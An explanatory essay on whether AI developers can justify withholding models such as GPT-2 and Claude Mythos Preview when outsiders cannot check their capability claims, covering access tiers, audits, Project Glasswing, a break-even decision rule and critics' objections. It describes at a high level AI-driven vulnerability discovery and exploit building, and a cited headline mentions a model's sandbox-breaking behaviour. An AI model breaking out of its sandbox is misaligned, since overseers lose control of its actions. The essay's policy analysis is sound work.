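# Can withholding an AI model be justified as a safety measure when outsiders cannot check what it can do?

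## What it means to restrict a model and to check its capabilities

Access to an AI model is restricted when only the developer and any users it approves can run the model. Companies keep many models private for commercial reasons. Less often, the stated reason is safety. The developer announces that a model exists, describes what it can do, and declines to release it, saying that people could misuse it. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs. Anthropic did it in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

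A developer that announces it is restricting a model for safety relies on a capability claim, a statement about what the model can do. Outsiders normally test such claims by using the model. Most of them can't use a restricted model, so they have to judge the danger largely from documents the developer wrote. How much of their ability to test the claim they lose depends on the type of restriction.

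### Degrees of access

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access to a model: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface (an API, which lets other software send the model requests), downloadable, and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar scale, with Google's Flamingo as an example of a model that users could not access at all and Meta's Llama 4 as one that they could download. Four levels are enough for discussing how a model's capabilities can be checked: downloadable weights, a public service, a programme for approved users, and internal use only.

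Outsiders can check a model's capabilities in four ways. They can run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They can try to replicate a reported result, with the same model or another one. They can audit the model inside the company, on terms the company sets. Or they can examine the model outputs that the developer chooses to publish. A check is independent if the developer neither employs nor directs the people who do it.

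When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone with enough computing power can run the model. Outsiders can test such an open-weight model themselves, so an audit of its abilities is mostly unnecessary. They can run any benchmark as often as they need for reliable statistics, train the model further to draw out abilities it does not show at first, and repeat the developer's experiment on the identical model years later, since nobody can alter or recall their copy. However, developers of open-weight models often withhold the training data and code, so a tester may be unable to tell whether the model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

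When a developer offers a model through a public service, such as a chat site or an API, it keeps the weights. Any customer can still run benchmarks and attempt replications, but only on the product with its safeguards in place. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that these safeguards can hide the full extent of a model's abilities, and that request limits can leave a tester with too few runs for a statistically significant result.

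In November 2026, Anthropic's product line included Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic reserves mainly for vetted organisations. The two share one underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). When Fable's filters block a high-risk cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. An outsider who ran a cybersecurity benchmark on Fable 5.2 would therefore be measuring Opus 4.8 some of the time, specifically on the tasks that prompted the restriction.

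A programme for approved users can run over the same interface as a public service, but only the people the developer selects can use it. They can run benchmarks and repeat results as far as their terms allow, often with fewer safeguards in the way. Those terms may be narrow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the developer's report of its own test results and risk judgements for the model, describes an agreement that confines partners to cybersecurity work. Because the developer selects its partners, a favourable report from one of them is somewhat weaker evidence than the same report from someone the developer did not choose.

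Everyone else can only examine the published outputs and try to replicate the results on a different model. If another model manages the same task, that is evidence about marginal risk, the harm the restricted model would add beyond what available tools already make possible. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the restricted model may be stronger or the tester may have built a worse scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, selects its targets and checks its answers.

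When a company restricts a model to internal use, only its employees can run it. Outsiders cannot benchmark the model or repeat a result on it unless the company invites them in, so checking its capabilities depends almost entirely on audits and the model's outputs.

### What audits and outputs can establish

Charnock and colleagues sort audits by how much access evaluators have to the model, what the company tells them, and how long they get. Black-box access lets evaluators send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning and sometimes with the safety filters switched off. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal numbers and lets evaluators train it further on their own data, which gives a firmer upper bound on what it can do. White-box access opens the internals fully, so evaluators can look for abilities that questioning alone would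 miss. Deeper access raises the risk that trade secrets or dangerous details leak, but Charnock and colleagues think companies can contain much of that risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or having evaluators work on site.

Information matters as much as depth of access. Evaluators who do not know how the company ran its own tests cannot tell whether a published score comes from a typical run or the best of many. Evaluators also often have too little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models treats 20 business days as the minimum for most outside evaluations, but the evaluators of two earlier Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, had about a week. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually do little more than run the tests they already have.

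Most writing on audits focuses on dangers that a company has missed or played down. When a company withholds a model, outsiders may also suspect it of overstating what the model can do. Giving evaluators more time and context should help here too, because they can rerun a surprising result before anyone bases a policy on it.

A developer can share a model's outputs more easily than access to the model. In May 2019, while still withholding the largest GPT-2 from the public, OpenAI released a dataset of text from all four sizes of the model, with roughly 250,000 samples for each size and sampling method. Researchers without access could use it to measure how the withheld model wrote in general. They could not do this with the samples in the original announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), because OpenAI had picked them by hand, and it admitted to "some meta-cherry-picking"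 in a footnote. A hand-picked example is a showcase finding, a result that a developer selects and publishes to illustrate what its model can do. If it holds up, it proves that the model did the task once. It doesn't show how often the model fails, what the successes cost or how much people helped, and a claim about danger usually depends on those facts.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

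Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company claimed that over a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are security flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. Anthropic said that every major operating system and every major web browser had some of these flaws, and that the model had, without human steering, found nearly all of the ones the company described in detail.

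It highlighted three findings. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The third was a combination of several flaws that the model had used to take full control of a machine through the Linux kernel, the core of the system that most servers run. The software's developers had patched the flaws in all three programs by the time of the announcement.

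Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos Preview's skill at building complete exploits, more than its ability to find flaws. An exploit is a working attack that uses a vulnerability. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the model with Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic's own staff ran both tests.

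Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It instead gave access through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software. The announcement named twelve launch members, counting Anthropic itself. Among the others were the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The Decoder reported about 50 companies, presumably by adding the two groups together. Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations. Of the donations, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to the open-source security projects Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. Anthropic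 also promised to publish a report on the lessons within 90 days.

Anthropic withheld both the model and the details of most of the flaws, for different reasons. It withheld the model because its skills could help attackers as well as defenders, and it made any wider release of models this capable depend on better safeguards. It withheld the details because over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet. This follows the practice of coordinated disclosure, in which security researchers tell a software maker about a flaw privately and publish it only after there has been time for a fix. The details are therefore withheld only for a limited time, while the restriction on the model has no set end date.

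Carlini and colleagues conceded that the missing details made some of their claims "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes of the documents they were withholding. A hash is a short string computed from a text so that any change to the text changes the string. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that the company held that exact text in April. A match rules out the possibility that the evidence was written later, but it cannot show that the flaw was serious or that the model worked alone.

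The evidence on severity comes from a sample of 198 of the model's reports, which professional contractors read by hand. They agreed with the model's severity rating exactly in 89% of cases and to within one level in 98%. According to the post, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws if the remaining reports were similar. That is a large assumption, because Anthropic sent the most severe reports to human reviewers, so the 198 may not resemble the thousands of others. Anthropic also hired the contractors, so their review is not an independent check in the sense used here.

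According to the system card, Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it. A footnote in the card states that the decision against general release does not stem from the requirements of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. So Anthropic restricted the model at its own discretion, and the policy gives outsiders no threshold for judging that choice. The company did give the model to external testers, including government bodies. One was the UK's AI Security Institute, and Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported the institute's mixed verdict.

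### Other restricted models

OpenAI followed within a week. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of the public GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) noted that scientists were warning that models trained on biological data could help someone design a pathogen. GPT-5.6 Sol, in June, differed in that the US government asked for it to be limited. OpenAI restricted only the strongest cyber features of GPT-6 Astra, as Axios reported in September 2026 in "OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools".

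| Date | Model | Restricted by | Open to | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | GPT-2 (full-size version) | OpenAI | OpenAI only; from May 2019 also partners in AI and security | Deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Project Glasswing members and other maintainers of critical software | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
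| 14 April 2026 | GPT-5.4-Cyber | OpenAI | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers | The model is "more permissive" than the public version |
| 16 April 2026 | GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI | Qualified customers, such as Amgen and Moderna | To keep access to legitimate research under strong security controls |
| 26 June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, for the US government | A small group of partners disclosed to the government | The government's request |
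| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (full cyber features) | OpenAI | A small group of testers | First OpenAI model at the "Critical" cyber level of its own risk framework |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Vetted organisations | Possible use in cyberattacks or dangerous weapons |

The restrictions in the table differ in what they withhold. The public could not use the full GPT-2 or Mythos Preview in any form. Several later restrictions cover a version with fewer safeguards, while a closely related model is on public sale. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* explained that Fable 5, which Anthropic began selling in June, uses the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5. Outsiders can roughly judge such a model's general strength with ordinary coding or reasoning tests, but they cannot test the particular abilities said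 to be dangerous. Sol's restriction was meant to last only weeks, which delays outside checks but does not prevent them.

Anthropic has also expanded Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Since October 2026, security teams have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access.

### Three senses of "justified"

People who argue over whether a restriction is justified are sometimes answering different questions. One is whether the developer acted reasonably on what it knew. Answering it means weighing the evidence the company had when it decided, public or not, against the benefits lost by keeping a useful tool from people who would have used it well. A company can act reasonably and later turn out to have been wrong. OpenAI wrote of its GPT-2 decision that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and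 that doubt is consistent with the decision being a reasonable precaution.

Whether outsiders have reason to believe the developer is a separate question, which depends only on the evidence available to them. In April 2026, a reader of the Mythos Preview announcement could examine three repaired flaws and a set of hashes, but had to take the thousands of other flaws on trust. If everything in the announcement was true, Anthropic might have been right to restrict the model, but the reader would still have been right to suspend judgement.

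Even if everybody agreed on the facts, they could still disagree about whether the developer should decide who gets access, because choosing who may use a powerful security tool also means choosing who gets to defend themselves first. OpenAI has written that it does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and proposes identity checks and objective criteria instead, though OpenAI designs the criteria. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that the usual schemes for graded release all describe decisions a developer makes about its own interface, and proposes that regulators run the tiers. Something close to this happened with Sol. The US government approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web (2026). OpenAI complied but objected to such a process becoming the "long-term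 default", Fortune (2026) reported. Even when a government decides who gets access, the public is no better able to test the claim about what the model can do.

There are three positions in this debate, and two of them had appeared by 2019. That year, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the withholding of GPT-2, and the fast.ai post *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* set out a case for release. On the first view, a developer that finds serious evidence of danger should restrict the model on that evidence alone, because it cannot take back a release and outside checks take time. Critics reply that nobody should defer to a claim that nobody else can test, especially when the company making it benefits from appearing to have the most powerful model. The middle view accepts restriction only if appointed outsiders can examine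 the model with enough access, information and time to contradict the developer.

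## The case for restricting access before outsiders can check

When a developer finds a dangerous ability in its own model, it has to decide who gets access before anyone else has examined the evidence. OpenAI faced this decision with GPT-2 and Anthropic with Mythos Preview, and both restricted access before explaining why. Eric Zelikman, then a Stanford student, defended OpenAI's choice in a 2019 essay for The Gradient. The two companies and Zelikman made four arguments for restricting access, some of which fit one model much better than the other.

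### A release is harder to undo than a delay

If a company withholds a model that turns out to be harmless, it can release the model later, though people lose whatever they would have done with it in the meantime. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019, nine months after announcing it. By then its researchers had found "minimal evidence of misuse" of the smaller versions (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019).

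If a company publishes the weights of a model that turns out to be harmful, it can't get them back. Shevlane points out in *The Artefacts of Intelligence* that AI researchers, unusually for scientists, often publish working systems that strangers can copy, modify and use, rather than just descriptions.

This argument fits GPT-2 better than Mythos Preview. Releasing GPT-2 meant publishing its weights. Anthropic sells its models as a service, so it could have switched off a general release of Mythos Preview if things went badly. In 2026 it interrupted access to the successor, Mythos 5. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, attributes the pause to a federal decision that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models. Anthropic later restored access for some US organisations with the government's approval.

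Even if the company had switched off the service, an attacker who had used the model for a week would have kept every flaw and exploit found in that time. The irreversible harm from a hosted model is therefore whatever happens before the company notices and reacts. That harm could still be large, but it is less than the harm from weights that circulate permanently.

Delay can also do permanent damage. If a wider release would have let a software maker find a flaw before a criminal did, releasing the model later does not help the people the criminal has already robbed.

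### Defenders can use the time

Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. Carlini and colleagues compare them to fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of random inputs to make it crash. When fuzzers became common, people worried that they would help attackers find flaws faster. They did, but they are now also a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues think attackers could have the advantage until defenders adapt to the new models, "if frontier labs aren't careful about how they release these models".

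The restriction is meant to give selected defenders time to fix what they can before other developers build comparable models, and Anthropic said it would "not be long" before they did. This argument supports restricting access only temporarily, because the defenders' head start loses its value once attackers can get a similar model elsewhere.

The idea is older than Mythos Preview. Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025) called it "differential access" in *Asymmetry by Design*, meaning that developers shape who can use AI cyber tools so that defence gains more than attack. According to a summary from IAPS, the think tank that published the report, they proposed open access for lower-risk capabilities and, for medium-risk ones, controlled distribution that favours certain defenders.

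Early access only helps if defenders can act on what they find. The team that coined the term later wrote in Lawfare that neither Anthropic's small group nor OpenAI's broader programme came with a concrete strategy for turning access into protection at the organisations that most need it. Anthropic's own figures give some support to this worry. Anthropic estimated that by 22 May 2026 it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. However, most of the reports were only a few weeks old, and Anthropic thinks it missed some patches that maintainers did not announce. Still, the number of people available to write fixes limits how much defenders gain from a head start.

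GPT-2 had no flaws for anyone to patch, but OpenAI wanted to give AI researchers time to discuss the implications of such models, and Zelikman wanted to give lawmakers time. He feared that companies and governments could use a cheap text generator to flood online discussions with fake grassroots opinion, in comments too short and varied for readers to recognise as automated.

Zelikman also saw GPT-2 as practice. He thought researchers should work out how to handle dangerous models on a case with limited consequences, before they faced a worse one. On this view, the restriction could be worthwhile even if GPT-2 was barely dangerous. That may be true, but a developer that restricts a model for this reason should say so openly, because its argument no longer depends on its capability claim being right.

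### Publishing the proof can spread the danger

The most convincing evidence that Mythos Preview could attack current software would have been working exploits for unpatched flaws, but publishing them would have let any attacker use them.

Waiting for a patch reduces this hazard but does not remove it. Many users install updates late, and attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview only the public identifiers of known flaws and references to the relevant code changes, and the model built working exploits without further help. One took less than a day and cost under $2,000. They say the same work used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. As models get better at this, defenders have less time to install a patch before someone can attack the flaw it fixes.

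Even an announcement without proof can attract people who might misuse a model. OpenAI monitored online forums for such people and found some discussing GPT-2, which Solaiman and colleagues attributed to media coverage of the original announcement. The discussion had declined by mid-May 2019, and the people involved showed little technical understanding, so this is mild evidence of a hazard. An announcement also shows rivals that a result is achievable. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though it had also published a technical paper, and some of the groups might have built a similar model anyway.

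The hazard justifies withholding only evidence that an attacker could use. An attacker would learn very little about how to break into anything from a success rate, a cost or a count of false positives (reports of flaws that are not there). Carlini and colleagues published some figures like this. They reported that they ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD for under $20,000 in total, and that it produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. Developers can give outsiders many more such figures without adding to the danger.

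### The developer has evidence that others lack

By the time of the April announcement, Anthropic had test results that no outsider could have had. In one test, Carlini and colleagues ran models on roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each run caused on a five-level scale, from a basic crash up to complete control of the program. Over about 7,000 runs, Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never got higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level on ten fully patched programs. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model to produce exploits overnight and had working ones by morning.

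If developers had to wait for public proof before restricting access, Anthropic would have had to set these results aside, and the proof might then have come from an attacker.

OpenAI had much less evidence when it delayed the release of GPT-2 in 2019. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi describes that delay as a general precaution by a company that "did not know what they had", and the Mythos Preview restriction as a response to a specific threat. OpenAI was also unsure how soon other laboratories would publish similar models.

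That second kind of uncertainty limits the whole argument from private evidence. Whether a restriction does any good depends partly on how soon rivals will catch up, how criminals would use the model and how quickly other people will patch their software. A developer knows better than anyone what its model did in testing, but it has no special knowledge of these things.

### A break-even rule

Comparing expected losses brings the four arguments together. Let p be the probability that the capability claim is true, H the harm that releasing the model would cause if the claim is true, r the share of that harm that restricting access would prevent, and C the loss from restricting access.

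If the developer releases the model, the expected harm is p × H. If it restricts the model, some of the harm happens anyway, because other developers build similar models or attackers find other means. The expected harm is then p × (1 − r) × H, and the developer's decision also costs C. Restricting is the better choice when

p × r × H > C

which is the same as saying that p has to be greater than C ÷ (r × H). That value of p is the break-even probability.

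C includes the loss of the model's good uses and, for defenders outside the programme, the loss of a tool. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (June 2026) noted that Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview to the EU, but that most of the world was excluded. C also includes the outside checks that no longer happen.

Here is the rule with invented numbers. Set H at 100 units of harm and C at 3.

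| Share of harm prevented (r) | Break-even probability (p) |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.6 |
| 0.03 | 1.0 |

If the restriction would prevent 30% of the harm, a 10% chance that the claim is true is enough to break even. A developer could then reasonably restrict a model while thinking that its own claim is probably false. This is the core of the precautionary case, and I think it is right as far as it goes: nobody needs proof of a danger before taking a cheap precaution against it. (We don't normally wait for proof of a fire before leaving a building.)

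If the restriction would prevent only 5% of the harm, the claim must be more likely true than not for the restriction to be justified. If it would prevent less than 3%, its drawbacks outweigh its benefits even if the claim is certainly true.

So a critic can accept everything a developer says about its model and still reject the restriction by arguing that r is too small. It may be too small in both cases. Zelikman conceded that someone would probably reproduce GPT-2 within months, and CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments expect China to match the new cyber models in slightly under a year, if it has not already.

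The rule also shows when a disagreement over p matters. Suppose the company has seen its own tests and puts p at 0.9, while a sceptic who has seen only the announcement puts it at 0.3. When r is 0.3, both should favour restricting, so they don't need to settle who is right about the model. When r is 0.05, the company should restrict and the sceptic should object, so an outside check would be very useful to them.

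The calculation so far treats restriction as a single permanent choice, but a delay is easier to undo. Suppose p is only 0.05 and r is 0.3. The expected benefit of restricting is 1.5, less than the loss of 3, so under the rule the company should release the model. Now suppose the company could hold the model back for one month, at a loss of 0.25, while outsiders find out whether the claim is true. There is a 5% chance that it is, in which case a full restriction prevents 30 units of harm for a loss of 3, a net gain of 27. The month's delay is therefore worth 0.05 × 27, or 1.35, well above the 0.25 it would lose. A short restriction can make sense on much weaker evidence than a long one, provided that someone uses the time to check the claim.

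### Is a withheld model like an undisclosed flaw?

OpenAI called its handling of GPT-2 an "experiment in responsible disclosure", using an older name for coordinated disclosure. That same month, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called the comparison "fundamentally useless". No software maker could fix the problem of convincing fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for releasing the model. EFF thought keeping the model secret would not make anyone safer over time, because powerful institutions would reproduce it while the public, who had to learn to live with such text, would understand it less.

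EFF was right about the vendor, since the nearest thing to a patch would have been a reliable detector of machine-written text, and OpenAI's delay did not produce one. In August 2019, OpenAI thought a usable detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate, and its research suggested that current methods reached only the low to mid-90s. The complaint about the missing date was fair in February but less so later, because in May OpenAI began releasing successively larger versions, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of its stance, and in November it released the last one. Other groups did reproduce the model, as EFF expected. OpenAI saw little misuse follow, but admitted it could not observe what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

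Whether the objection also applies to Mythos Preview depends on whether we mean the model or the flaws it discovered. The comparison is exact for the flaws, because each one has a maintainer who can fix it and Anthropic has set itself a deadline for publishing the details.

Even if maintainers patched every flaw that Mythos Preview has found, the model could still find new ones, including in code that nobody has written yet. Only Anthropic can address this, by building safeguards that block dangerous requests. In May 2026 Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. It hoped to have them "in the near future".

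A further difference seems to me more important. In coordinated disclosure, the researcher and the vendor are usually separate, so the researcher can pressure the vendor by setting a deadline and publishing if the vendor does nothing. A developer that withholds its own model until its own safeguards are ready has both roles, and nobody outside can hold it to a date.

About two months after the original announcement, Anthropic gave the public most of the abilities of a stronger model, Mythos 5, by releasing Fable 5, the version with added safeguards. But the advanced cyber abilities that prompted the restriction remain limited to vetted users, and EFF's complaint about the missing date still applies to them.

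In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain why comparing AI research to software flaws misleads people. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, and AI researchers had assumed the same of their own work without checking. Shevlane and Dafoe say that whether disclosure favours defenders depends on factors such as whether an adequate defence is possible and whether others would make the same discovery independently. For Mythos Preview, a defence exists for each flaw, and others will probably build similar models soon. This supports telling maintainers first to give them a head start, but lends little support to restricting a model indefinitely.

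### Could a large enough harm excuse any restriction?

If a developer raises H from 100 to 10,000 and leaves r at 0.05 and C at 3, the break-even probability drops from 60% to 0.6%. Anyone who can imagine a terrible enough outcome could therefore use the rule to justify withholding almost any model. EFF made a similar complaint about GPT-2. It said that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of general risks without "any semblance of a rigorous risk assessment", so readers could not judge how large the harm might be.

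The rule makes some unreasonable numbers easier to spot, though it can't prevent someone from choosing them. The probability p belongs to a particular claim about harm, so a developer that changes the claim has to estimate p again. For example, much more has to be true for harm to happen under the claim "This model would let amateurs shut down a country's power grid" than under "This model can write exploits for common software." If the grid shutdown is a hundred times worse and a hundred times less likely, p × H is the same for both claims. Evidence that the model can write exploits is not enough to establish that it would let amateurs shut down a power grid.

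C may also have to rise with H. A model that is extremely useful for breaking into software is probably also extremely useful for securing it, so defenders without access lose more. If H and C both rise a hundredfold in the example, to 10,000 and 300, the break-even probability goes back to 60%. A developer that assumes its model is enormously powerful when estimating the harm has to assume the same when estimating what excluded people lose.

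In some fields, outsiders can compare a proposed H with known losses. Anthropic says the worldwide cost of cybercrime is hard to estimate, but puts it at perhaps $500 billion a year. If a freely available model raised that by 2% for a year (an invented figure), the harm would be $10 billion. A developer whose case for restriction needed a harm of several trillion dollars would have to explain why it expected so much more. The commentator foxphilip, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, points out that harms in other domains may be harder to recover from than cyberattacks, and mentions biological risk. A high H may be reasonable there, but outsiders have less to test it against when there is no comparable record of past losses.

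The objection does show that a developer needs to defend all four quantities, including the ones that count against restriction. In May 2019, OpenAI listed some factors it had considered for the next GPT-2 release: how easily various users could generate coherent text, when others were likely to replicate the model, what evidence of use it had seen and how much demand existed for good uses. These match the terms of the rule fairly closely. OpenAI attached no numbers to them and said it was still uncertain about some. Solaiman and colleagues later wrote that weighing harms against benefits before publication had been difficult, and called for "principled decision-making frameworks".

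## The case against trusting claims about a locked model

The break-even rule needs a value for p, the probability that the developer's claim is true. Critics of these restrictions think outsiders have no sound way to estimate it for a model they can't use. Their argument has three steps:

1. A capability claim earns belief by surviving tests that its author does not control.
2. When a model is locked, almost nobody except its developer can run such tests.
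3. So a claim about a locked model has too little support to justify the restriction.

Outside tests matter because a developer that tests its own model chooses the tasks, the number of attempts and the results it publishes. Even an honest team can settle on tasks that happen to suit the model. An outsider can pick a task the developer never considered, and has no reason to hide a failure. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told CNN Business in September 2026 that scientific claims have to be falsifiable: "You need to be able to prove or disprove them." She was discussing predictions that AI will kill everyone, but her point also applies to claims about a locked model.

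Suppose an outsider doubts that Mythos Preview built 181 working Firefox exploits. If the weights were public, she could rebuild the test, run it several hundred times and count the working exploits. Without the model, she can only run the test on other models, and their results could not show that Anthropic's count was wrong.

Benchmarks are not much help either. Carlini and colleagues explain that Mythos Preview had come close to the maximum on most of their usual security benchmarks, so they turned to searching for zero-days in real software. The advantage of using flaws nobody knew about is that the model can't have read about them in training. When they gave it known Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. But outsiders can hardly repeat this test. They don't know what a flaw is until the software maker has a patch, and once the details are public, any later model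 may have read them.

### What outsiders could not establish in April

Security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) that the public had seen only "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". They particularly wanted to know how often the model had flagged sound code as vulnerable. They wrote that researchers studying similar models had found that an AI which catches nearly every real bug also reports plausible but nonexistent ones in patched code.

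The system card does little to help outsiders check the claim of "thousands" of flaws, which appears only in the announcement and the technical post. According to flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, only seven of the card's 244 pages cover cybersecurity, and they contain no count of zero-days, no breakdown by severity and no false-positive rate.

The technical post by Carlini and colleagues partly supplies each of the five facts that critics said were missing, so it is more informative than some of the criticism suggests.

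| Missing fact | What the technical post reported | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per success | About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD and several hundred on FFmpeg; more than half of 40 attempts to exploit known Linux flaws succeeded | Number of runs behind the thousands of unnamed flaws |
| False-positive rate | No false positives so far in FFmpeg | A rate for all findings |
| Human help | None after the first prompt for almost all the flaws found; staff helped to make some browser exploits more serious | How many exploits had such help |
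| Cost | Under $20,000 for OpenBSD, about $10,000 for FFmpeg, and under $1,000 and $2,000 for two Linux exploits | Total cost of the search, including the human reviewers |
| Comparison on the same tests | Anthropic's own Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Other companies' models and existing security tools |

The post includes failures as well as successes. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it failed to exploit any of them that way. It also failed to build a working attack from a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart. But the examples the post describes at length are showcase findings. Carlini and colleagues say they chose the two Linux exploits because these "best demonstrate the model's capabilities".

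The well-known Firefox result is hard to interpret. Carlini and colleagues say that Opus 4.6 had "several hundred" attempts but give no exact number for either model, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. The omission is unfortunate because, according to Cheng and colleagues, building exploits was the skill that worried Anthropic most. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox, which is meant to stop a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Schneier and Lie described the results as "181 usable attacks", which is too generous to the model because an attacker on a real machine would also have needed a way out of the sandbox.

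The post's evidence about false positives depends on the type of flaw. For memory errors, where a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, an automatic tool can confirm that the fault is real, so Carlini and colleagues could say that they had not yet met a false positive in FFmpeg. No such tool exists for logic flaws, such as a login page that lets someone in without a password, and Carlini and colleagues admit that they can't validate those as reliably. The contractors' review of 198 reports does not show how many were false positives, because the post gives only how often the contractors agreed with the model about severity. A real bug may also have no bearing on security. According to Tom's Hardware, Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, found many such bugs among the model's results.

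Anthropic later published better figures, which Davi Ottenheimer examined in a sceptical post on the flyingpenguin blog. By Ottenheimer's reading, the model had produced 23,019 findings and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People had checked 1,752, and 90.6% of those were real, leaving roughly 165 false alarms. This is strong evidence against the fear that false alarms might outnumber real flaws, at least among the findings rated high or critical. It is weaker evidence about the other 16,800 or so. In April, Anthropic was also using a second copy of the model to filter out mistaken or trivial reports. If it still was, the model's unfiltered output would contain more errors than these figures suggest.

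The post is fairly clear about how much human help the model had in individual cases. Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD with no help after the initial request. An outside security company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. People built the scaffold and chose which software to search, so "without human help" describes only what happened after that.

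The lack of comparisons seems the most serious of the five gaps, because marginal risk depends on what other tools can do. Khlaaf pointed out that Anthropic did not compare the model with existing automated security tools, and the post indeed contains no side-by-side test on equal budgets. Anthropic's crash test does provide some indirect evidence. The programs the model took over came from OSS-Fuzz, a project that helps secure open-source software by fuzzing it, so existing tools had already had a chance to find their flaws.

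Comparisons with other companies' models were also missing for cybersecurity, where they mattered. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several general benchmarks. For CyberGym, which measures how well a model exploits real software flaws, the article gives scores only for Anthropic's own models, 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Opus 4.6. A reader in April could see that Anthropic had improved on its earlier work, but not whether a model already on sale elsewhere was close behind. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported that outsiders soon began testing public models on the findings Anthropic had showcased.

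### What the critics want

Khlaaf objects mainly to the lack of independent testing. In comments excerpted by the AI Now Institute, she said Anthropic could pass off its refusal to release the model, even to a few independent testers, as a public service. In her view, the refusal mainly makes it harder for experts to check the company's claims. But Ajder, another commentator in the same article, thought the claims appeared substantial and did not see the announcement as "security theatre". In September 2026, Khlaaf argued in Nature that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as airlines and banks do.

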